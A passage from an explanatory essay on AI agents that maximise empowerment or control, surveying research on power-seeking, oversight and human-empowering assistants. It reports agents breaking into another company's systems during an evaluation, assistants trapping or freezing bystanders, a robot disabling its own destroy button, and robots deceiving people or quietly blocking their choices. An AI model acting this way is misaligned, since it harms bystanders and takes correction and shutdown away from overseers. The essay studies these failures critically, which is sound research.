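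Thorstad adds that language models understand morality well enough to interpret crude instructions sensibly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. A model's answer about an imaginary plan is weak evidence of how it will act with real tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of METR's investigation, said that the agents had also worked to get better internet access because it might be generally useful. This is a real case of agents seeking a resource useful for many goals, though on a far smaller scale than the catastrophe Thorstad doubts.

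In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its goals. The claim is therefore often not enough to predict what an agent will do. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

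These doubts are less reassuring about an agent designed to maximise its own empowerment. Such an agent seeks control as its final goal, not just as a means, so nobody has to show that another goal would give it a reason to. Thorstad's point about competing values doesn't apply, because the agent has only one objective. Tarsney's difficulty in ranking options doesn't arise either, because empowerment gives every state a number once the designer has fixed the sensors and the horizon.

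How much harm such an agent would do still depends on its abilities and surroundings. One that already had as much control as it could measure might do nothing, but one that could always gain more, or had to defend what it had, would have a lasting reason to compete with people.

### Groups of agents that maximise control

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) studies several such agents sharing a world. The method calculates each agent's empowerment by treating its own actions as a signal to its future self and the other agents' actions as interference, so the more the others disturb an agent's future, the less control it has.

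Shah and colleagues first simulated two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. A separate agent turned each pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. They varied the strength of the two motors and let each agent maximise its own empowerment.

When one motor was much stronger, its agent tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon restricted the weaker pendulum. When the motors were similarly strong, both agents could reach the upright position together. Shah and colleagues call these outcomes dominance and cooperation. A cooperating agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant one, so cooperation depended on neither agent being strong enough to dominate.

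When one agent maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own, the helped agent could stand upright with much weaker motors, including some too weak for it to stand without help.

The result was different in a simulated flock of 125 agents, which moved at constant speed and tended to line up with their neighbours. Each agent could adjust its own turning. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, the whole flock soon faced the same way and each agent lost most of its control over its direction. Maximising their own empowerment split the flock into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

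The pendulum result is good evidence that the same objective can have very different social effects depending on how strong the agents are and how they interact. It is weaker evidence about people and machines, because the pendulums had no way to negotiate, make threats or form alliances, and "dominance" here means that one pendulum held another down. Still, the stronger pendulum had no rule telling it to restrict the weaker one, so a designer can't rely on agents that maximise control to cooperate if one of them becomes much stronger than the rest.

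### Limiting the maximisation

One remedy is to tell the agent to stop once it has enough of the quantity, but this turns the general objective back into a task that ends. An agent told to reach 3 bits of control in the four rooms, for example, would be finished as soon as it understood the hub.

Quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, are a softer alternative to maximising. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what a person might do, and chooses at random from the part that scores highest on the objective. If it chooses from the best 10%, no behaviour can become more than ten times as likely as before. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under ordinary behaviour then has at most a one-in-100,000 chance. The same limit applies to discoveries, so an equally rare invention also remains very rare. The agent could explore further by repeatedly starting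 again from its latest behaviour, but the limits would multiply, and after six rounds the guarantee would allow a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain.

### Side constraints

A designer can instead forbid certain effects and let the agent maximise within those limits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an agent keeps constant every attribute its proxy omits, and the proxy values the others correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain.

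In the recommendation example, this would prevent the fall to 14.1, but also any improvement. Diversity and well-being start at 7 each and already use 98 of the 100 units available. With both fixed, revenue and quality can't total more than 2, so total value stays at 16 instead of reaching 20.

Restricting side effects limits an open-ended agent more, because it is supposed to have effects that nobody listed in advance. If it may change only what is listed, it can produce very little that is new. If it may change anything that isn't prohibited, the constraint protects only what the designer remembered to prohibit, and the specification problem returns. Narrow constraints are more promising. A rule against locking anyone out of a room, for example, would protect the person in the switch room and leave the agent free to try most other things.

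### Human oversight

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get better results when a person can keep changing the proxy. If the person first lets the system trade revenue against diversity while everything else stays fixed, both settle at 5 and total value rises from 16 to 18. If the person then lets it trade quality against well-being, the total reaches 20. In the general model, repeating this with whichever attributes currently matter most and least leads to the best possible state if people's preferences and the resource limit have suitably smooth shapes.

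This relies on a person knowing what they value at each stage and being able to change the objective before the system has gone too far. The system must also not interfere with these changes. An agent that maximises control may have a reason to interfere, because a person who can redirect it or switch it off can reduce its options.

People can also correct a reward after seeing what it leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired rewards aren't hackable under the more forgiving test in *Correlated Proxies*, so the best policy for such a reward does at least as well as the base policy. This guarantees only a minimum, whereas an open-ended agent would ideally go far beyond ordinary behaviour.

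Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it. An open-ended agent makes this harder because it never finishes learning. People who check the agent in March may learn little about what it will do in June, so they would have to repeat the checks or freeze the agent between them. Freezing the agent makes it easier to assess but interrupts the learning that was supposed to continue.

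In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) treat it as a central difficulty that the surprises that make open-ended systems valuable also make them hard to control. They ask whether people can control the creativity of such systems productively and predictably. Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, agree that constant change makes it hard to keep a system predictable and aligned with what people want. They propose ways to reduce the risks and call on the groups involved to support safe development.

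Close supervision also limits how much an agent can explore. If an agent produces a thousand results a day and its supervisors can assess 20, they must either slow it down by a factor of 50 or let most results go unchecked. They could limit its exploration less by letting it explore freely in a simulation and reviewing only the results that leave the simulation. But the agent could then learn only what the simulation contains, and the supervisors would still have to recognise a dangerous result that nobody had seen before.

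## Making human agency the objective

An agent that maximises its own control may have a reason to take control away from people. One proposed remedy is to keep empowerment as the objective but measure it for the people the agent works with rather than for the agent.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to guess the goal may wrongly open door B and leave the person stuck. A robot that maximises the person's control opens both B and C, without needing to know the goal. It leaves door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

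The main appeal of making human agency the objective is that an agent could help people without inferring their goals, since nearly everyone can use more control, whatever they want. An agent that has to infer people's goals can easily get them wrong, because people often act against their own goals, change their minds or don't know what they want.

The proposal also changes the four-rooms example. An agent that maximises its own control waits in the hub and never uses its options. If a person stands in the hub, the agent can keep the doors unlocked while the person decides which room to enter. People want things, so they do leave the hub. But much of the open-endedness then comes from the person, and an agent that has already given them every option it can provide has nothing left to do.

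In the help room, the agent's choice would depend on the kind of help. If the right button gives the person a key, they can do more afterwards, so the agent has a reason to press it. If the button instead plays a song the person loves, their control stays the same and the agent has no reason to press it.

### From the laws of robotics to assistants

In *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) start from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. They suggest replacing the laws with three kinds of empowerment: the person's own, the person's influence over the robot, and the robot's own. For example, an injured person can do less, so a robot that maximises the person's empowerment has a reason to prevent injuries.

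Cannell (2022), in the online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that in the long run, very different goals call for much the same control over the future, so an AI that maximised humanity's empowerment would not need to learn most of what people value. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, worry that an AI that does what people intend can also change what they intend. They therefore want designers to make preserving people's long-term agency a separate requirement.

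These are arguments about very capable systems. The experiments have involved much simpler ones.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Du and colleagues simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks in the centre of a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The researchers compared an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment with others that inferred the goal from the person's movements.

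| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The failures occurred when an assistant moved a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block away, because the block restricted the person. Guessing the goal was faster when the candidate goals included the right one, but much less reliable when they didn't.

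The researchers then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with an assistant that shared the controls. The assistant received a reward for successful landings but couldn't see the landing site. One version also received a bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The researchers estimated controllability from how much the craft's final position varied across ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% of the time without the bonus.

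This supports adding control to a task reward, but not maximising control alone. Du and colleagues report that when the bonus for control was too large, their assistant kept the craft hovering, where it could still go anywhere, and prevented it from landing even though the player wanted to land.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extended the approach to larger worlds by using effective empowerment, which ignores options the person never uses. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with an assistant trained this way, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the scores were 8.4, 6.0 and 6.0. The paper did not test the method with real people.

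The paper also proves a link between empowerment and reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is the person's total effective empowerment, J is the average reward they obtain, β measures how consistently they choose better actions and e is about 2.72. If empowerment is high, the average reward can't be very low. But the average covers all the goals the person might have had, under the assumption that these are spread evenly over the possible states of the world. The person must also be able to reach every state, and the agent must look far enough ahead. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that someone with one particular goal will get closer to it.

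### A coding assistant that stops early

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. These assistants often start with useful code, then add code that assumes a decision the programmer hadn't made. The programmer accepts the whole block and then has to fix part of it.

The training method finds a place to stop. It takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how likely each continuation was. It then keeps the longest continuation, of i tokens (words or parts of words), for which

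−log₂ p(next i tokens | program so far) < η.

The designer chooses the threshold η. If η is 4, the continuation must have a probability above 1/16. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The first four together have a probability of about 0.25, but all five have only about 0.05, so the method keeps four. The researchers train the assistant to produce these continuations and then stop.

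The method is connected to empowerment because the next token can't give a programmer more influence over the rest of the program than the token's entropy. Typing a predictable token gives the programmer almost no control, so the assistant may as well type it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much control. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The method finds the points where a programmer's next step is uncertain, and only some of these are important decisions.

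Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on 4,138 programming questions with solutions written by another language model. They tested the assistants with a simulated programmer on a separate set of competitive programming problems. The success rate was on average 192% higher than with an assistant that had learnt from continuations of other lengths.

They also ran a study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the extra training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

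| Result | Trained to empower | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

In the main result, 14 of the 18 participants preferred the new assistant. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 1.5% of the time, which matches the reported p-value of 0.015. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to about 3%. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence of a preference but a poor estimate of its size, since the share of similar people who would prefer the new assistant could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 94%.

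The acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, though people still rejected about 92% of the suggestions. The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, so each person accepted fewer from it (roughly 17) than from the rival (21). The difference in acceptance rates (p = 0.0002) is based on nearly 10,000 suggestions, but only 18 people received them, while working on two problems. A smaller majority, 61%, found the new assistant's suggestions more relevant, and this could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

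*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* claims, in its summary for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, the first evidence that researchers can train an assistant to empower people in a real setting. This claim is too strong, because the study compared preferences, acceptance and deletions but did not measure the participants' control. People may have liked the assistant because it interrupted them less and its suggestions were about half as long. That is still useful to anyone designing a coding assistant. Testing whether the theory of empowerment explains this preference would require a comparison with other assistants that make equally short and infrequent suggestions.

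### The bystander in the corridor

A nurse's robot shares a corridor with patients and other staff, whereas a programmer working alone has no bystanders. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied what happens to bystanders. They built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds, each with an assistant, a user it is meant to help and a bystander.

The user and the bystander each received a reward for reaching a star, in some grids only after touching a key. Both could stand on the star at once, so they had no need to compete. Depending on the version, the assistant could push and pull neighbouring boxes, only push them, act from outside the grid to move any box, or do that and also freeze the bystander for four steps.

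They trained assistants with four objectives, none of which required knowing the user's goal. These were the user's empowerment, estimated as if the user moved at random; the variance measure from the spacecraft experiment; the number of places the user could reach; and the entropy of where the user might end up.

All four objectives led to assistants that reduced the bystander's empowerment in all four kinds of grid. In one, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box along a narrow corridor, which trapped the bystander there. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped out of the way. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so more often as training went on. Its objective contained nothing about harming anyone, but a frozen bystander was less likely to get in the user's way.

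Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the star to make 110 versions of one grid. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, so the harm didn't depend on a conflict between the two people's goals. All 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the result doesn't show how common such harm would be elsewhere. The researchers designed the grids with a bottleneck and placed the user in a trapped corner, and they note that the effect doesn't occur in every layout.

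One remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, an assistant with this objective increased it in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell significantly. Yang and colleagues therefore doubt that this is a good objective for an assistant meant to help one person. The assistant would also need to know what actions were available to every other person nearby.

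Part of this loss seems unavoidable, since an assistant that has to consider two people will sometimes do less for one of them. A hospital would probably accept a robot that helped the nurse more slowly if it no longer trapped patients. Another weakness of adding up people's empowerment is that the sum can rise while one person loses all of theirs.

### A measure of power that counts inequality

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective meant for whole populations. It replaces channel capacity with people's ability to achieve goals, and gives extra weight to those who can achieve the least. The robot has a list of goals that each person might have and a model of how they would behave if they had each goal, but it doesn't try to learn which goals they actually have.

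The calculation starts with a person's capability to attain a single goal g. In state s this is

C(g, s) = 1 if the goal is already attained, and otherwise γₕ E[C(g, s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over what might happen and γₕ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The capability is 0 if everything ends before the person attains the goal. With γₕ = 0.9, a goal that someone has a 50% chance of attaining in exactly two steps, and no chance of attaining later, has a capability of 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. The behaviour model includes people's mistakes and what they expect of others, so an option that someone is likely to bungle counts for less.

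The person's individual power combines their capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

Heitzig and Potham recommend setting ζ to 2. A goal the person can attain with certainty then counts as 1 and a goal with a 50% chance counts as 0.25, so four 50% goals count as much as one guaranteed goal. Someone who can attain any of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power, which equals their ordinary empowerment.

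The power of everyone together is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum now covers people and ξ controls how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, each person adds one divided by their effective number of goals to the sum, and a smaller sum means a higher P. A person with very few goals therefore dominates the result.

Suppose Ana can attain eight goals with certainty and Ben can attain two, ignoring delays. Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 1, so P = −log₂(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.68. A robot can make one of three changes.

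| Robot's action | Ana's goals | Ben's goals | Sum of their bits | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door for Ben | 8 | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1.42 |
| Open a door for Ana | 16 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0.83 |
| Give Ben's room to Ana | 64 | 1 | 6 + 0 = 6 | −0.02 |

A robot that maximised the sum would take Ben's room away. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, opening a door for Ben is the best of the three actions and taking his room away is the worst. No further gain for Ana could make up for Ben's loss.

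The robot also has to consider the future. It calculates long-term power as

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ],

where Pₜ is everyone's power t steps from now and γᵣ discounts later steps. Larger values of η make the robot try harder to avoid periods of very low power, and larger values of ρ make it more averse to uncertainty.

Finally, the robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects after that action. This soft maximisation favours better actions without always choosing the best one. If Ana and Ben's situation lasts only one step and η = ρ = 1, Q equals P. With β = 1, the robot opens Ben's door 49% of the time and gives his room away 18% of the time. With β = 5, these figures are 88% and 0.6%. A low β limits the damage if the robot's model is wrong, because its choices depend less on its estimates, but it also makes the robot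 more likely to choose actions that are harmful by those same estimates.

### What the axioms leave open

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms, much as Bowling and colleagues did for reward. One axiom is that adding a goal a person can't reach shouldn't change their power. Another is that power over two unrelated areas of life should add up. Together with several others, these axioms imply that individual power must be the logarithm of a sum of terms in which C is raised to an exponent.

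The axioms don't determine the values of γₕ, γᵣ, ζ, ξ, η, ρ and β, so a designer has to choose them. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula for C because it was the simplest that satisfied their conditions. The axioms allowed three kinds of formula for combining power over time and three for combining it across uncertain outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham picked the ones that discourage uncertainty and inequality over time.

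These choices can decide who loses out. Suppose everyone in a group has 1 bit of power. With ξ = 1, the robot will never take away one person's last choice to benefit one other person, however much that person gains, but it may do so if two others gain enough. In general, a person's last choice is protected against gains to k others only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, so protecting it against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

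The list of possible goals matters at least as much. The axioms treat all goals alike, so losing the chance to see a doctor counts the same as losing the chance to paint a wall in one particular shade. If the list includes a hundred goals for different shades and only one for seeing a doctor, the robot has more reason to protect access to paint than access to the doctor. Heitzig and Potham recognise that listing many variations of a goal can distort the measure, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The result would then depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states, just as judgements of agency depend on a frame of reference.

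### Confirmation, off-switches and false beliefs

Heitzig and Potham work out what a robot with this objective would do in several small invented situations. Some of the results are appealing. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but this one takes into account that people make more mistakes with long menus. The best number of options is about

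(e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where b measures how reliably the person picks what they want. With b = 2 and ζ = 2, the robot offers about six.

The robot also asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and γₕ is 0.99, the robot does best to ask once before obeying. This raises the person's capability to get what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay and the chance of a mistaken answer. Heitzig and Potham show that the robot would also make binding promises about its future behaviour, since people can plan better when they know what it will do.

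The results on switching the robot off are less comforting. In the paper's example, the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a button that destroys it. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless people depend heavily on its help or it expects them to press the button too often. But for most settings it disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently reduce what people could do.

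This conclusion is reasonable if the robot really is helping. People would most want to destroy the robot if its model of them were badly wrong, but the robot would use that same model to decide whether to let them. Keeping the off-switch outside the robot's control would avoid the problem, but the protection would then come from that restriction and not from the objective.

Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another. If two groups distrusted each other but would both gain by cooperating, the robot could help them by making each think the other was more trustworthy than it was. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such deception. The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

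All of these predictions come from simplified cases or informal reasoning. The robot in these cases has an accurate model of a small world, but a real system would have to learn its model of people and could get it wrong. Heitzig and Potham leave scalable methods and experiments to later work, and call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

### When people want fewer options

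People often give up options on purpose. Parents have fewer choices about where to travel, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that an assistant shouldn't therefore discourage anyone from having children. Du and colleagues concede the point in a simpler case, where someone has to lose control to reach a goal inside a tunnel.

Defenders of the approach can reply that an assistant that blocks a person's choice also reduces that person's power. If a robot never lets anyone enter the tunnel, nobody can attain the goal of being inside it, which Heitzig and Potham count as a loss. They conclude that the robot will pause to check an irreversible order but will eventually obey it.

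This proof, however, applies to a robot that gives no weight to the person's later power. Suppose someone has 100 goals that they can pursue without losing any of the others. They could also join a monastery for life, which would leave them only four goals. Keeping the monastery open raises their power from 6.64 bits to 6.66, while joining would reduce it to 2. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and the robot gives equal weight to the present and one later period, it does better by locking the monastery whenever it puts the chance of the person joining above about 0.08%. If it considered all 101 goals equally likely, it would put the chance at about 1% and lock the monastery.

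The reply therefore works only when the forbidden choice is a large share of what the person can do. Most big commitments are single choices that rule out many others, so such a robot would tend to prevent them. It might do this gently, for instance by making the monastery hard to find, and the person might never notice.

Someone may also want fewer options because they don't trust themselves. A person trying to stop smoking may ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. Heitzig and Potham's robot can handle part of this, because it tends not to offer things that it predicts people will use to harm themselves. But it would decide by comparing the person's present and future power, whereas the friend hides the cigarettes because the smoker asked.

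Du and colleagues suggest a more promising answer, which is to combine empowerment with some knowledge of what people want. Their grid experiment shows why this could work. Inferring the goal was faster when the assistant knew which goals were plausible, but when it was mistaken, switching to empowerment would have freed the person. Heitzig and Potham similarly suggest giving more weight to goals that a person seems likely to have. If the robot learnt that someone had wanted to join the monastery for years, that goal would count for more than the other hundred.

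This would remove much of the objection but also much of the original appeal, because the assistant would again have to guess people's goals and could do harm by guessing wrong. It would still have a safer fallback than an assistant that relied on its guess alone.

### Whose agency counts

Someone still has to decide whose control an assistant should maximise. The coding assistant served whoever was typing. Yang and colleagues' assistant served the user until the researchers added the bystander. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that designers have to consider how unequally power is already distributed. It also warns that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that minimised somebody's control. A government could use such an agent against its opponents.

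Heitzig and Potham count everyone and give the least powerful the most weight. This rules out some abuses but doesn't settle who "everyone" is. Each additional person with limited power lowers P, because they add a positive amount to the sum. P started at 0.68 bits with both Ana and Ben in the calculation, but would have started at 3 with Ana alone. If the calculation included people only once they were born, the robot could raise its score by discouraging births. If it included future people from the start, the designer would have to decide how many to count and what they might want. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind in very large settings, along with disputes about who counts as human.

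People also differ in how much control they want an assistant to preserve. Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a corridor that heavy objects block. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the other end. Clearing the path preserves more of the person's control, and someone recovering from an injury may want to walk. An exhausted person may prefer to be carried, and an assistant that maximised their agency would have to learn this preference from them.
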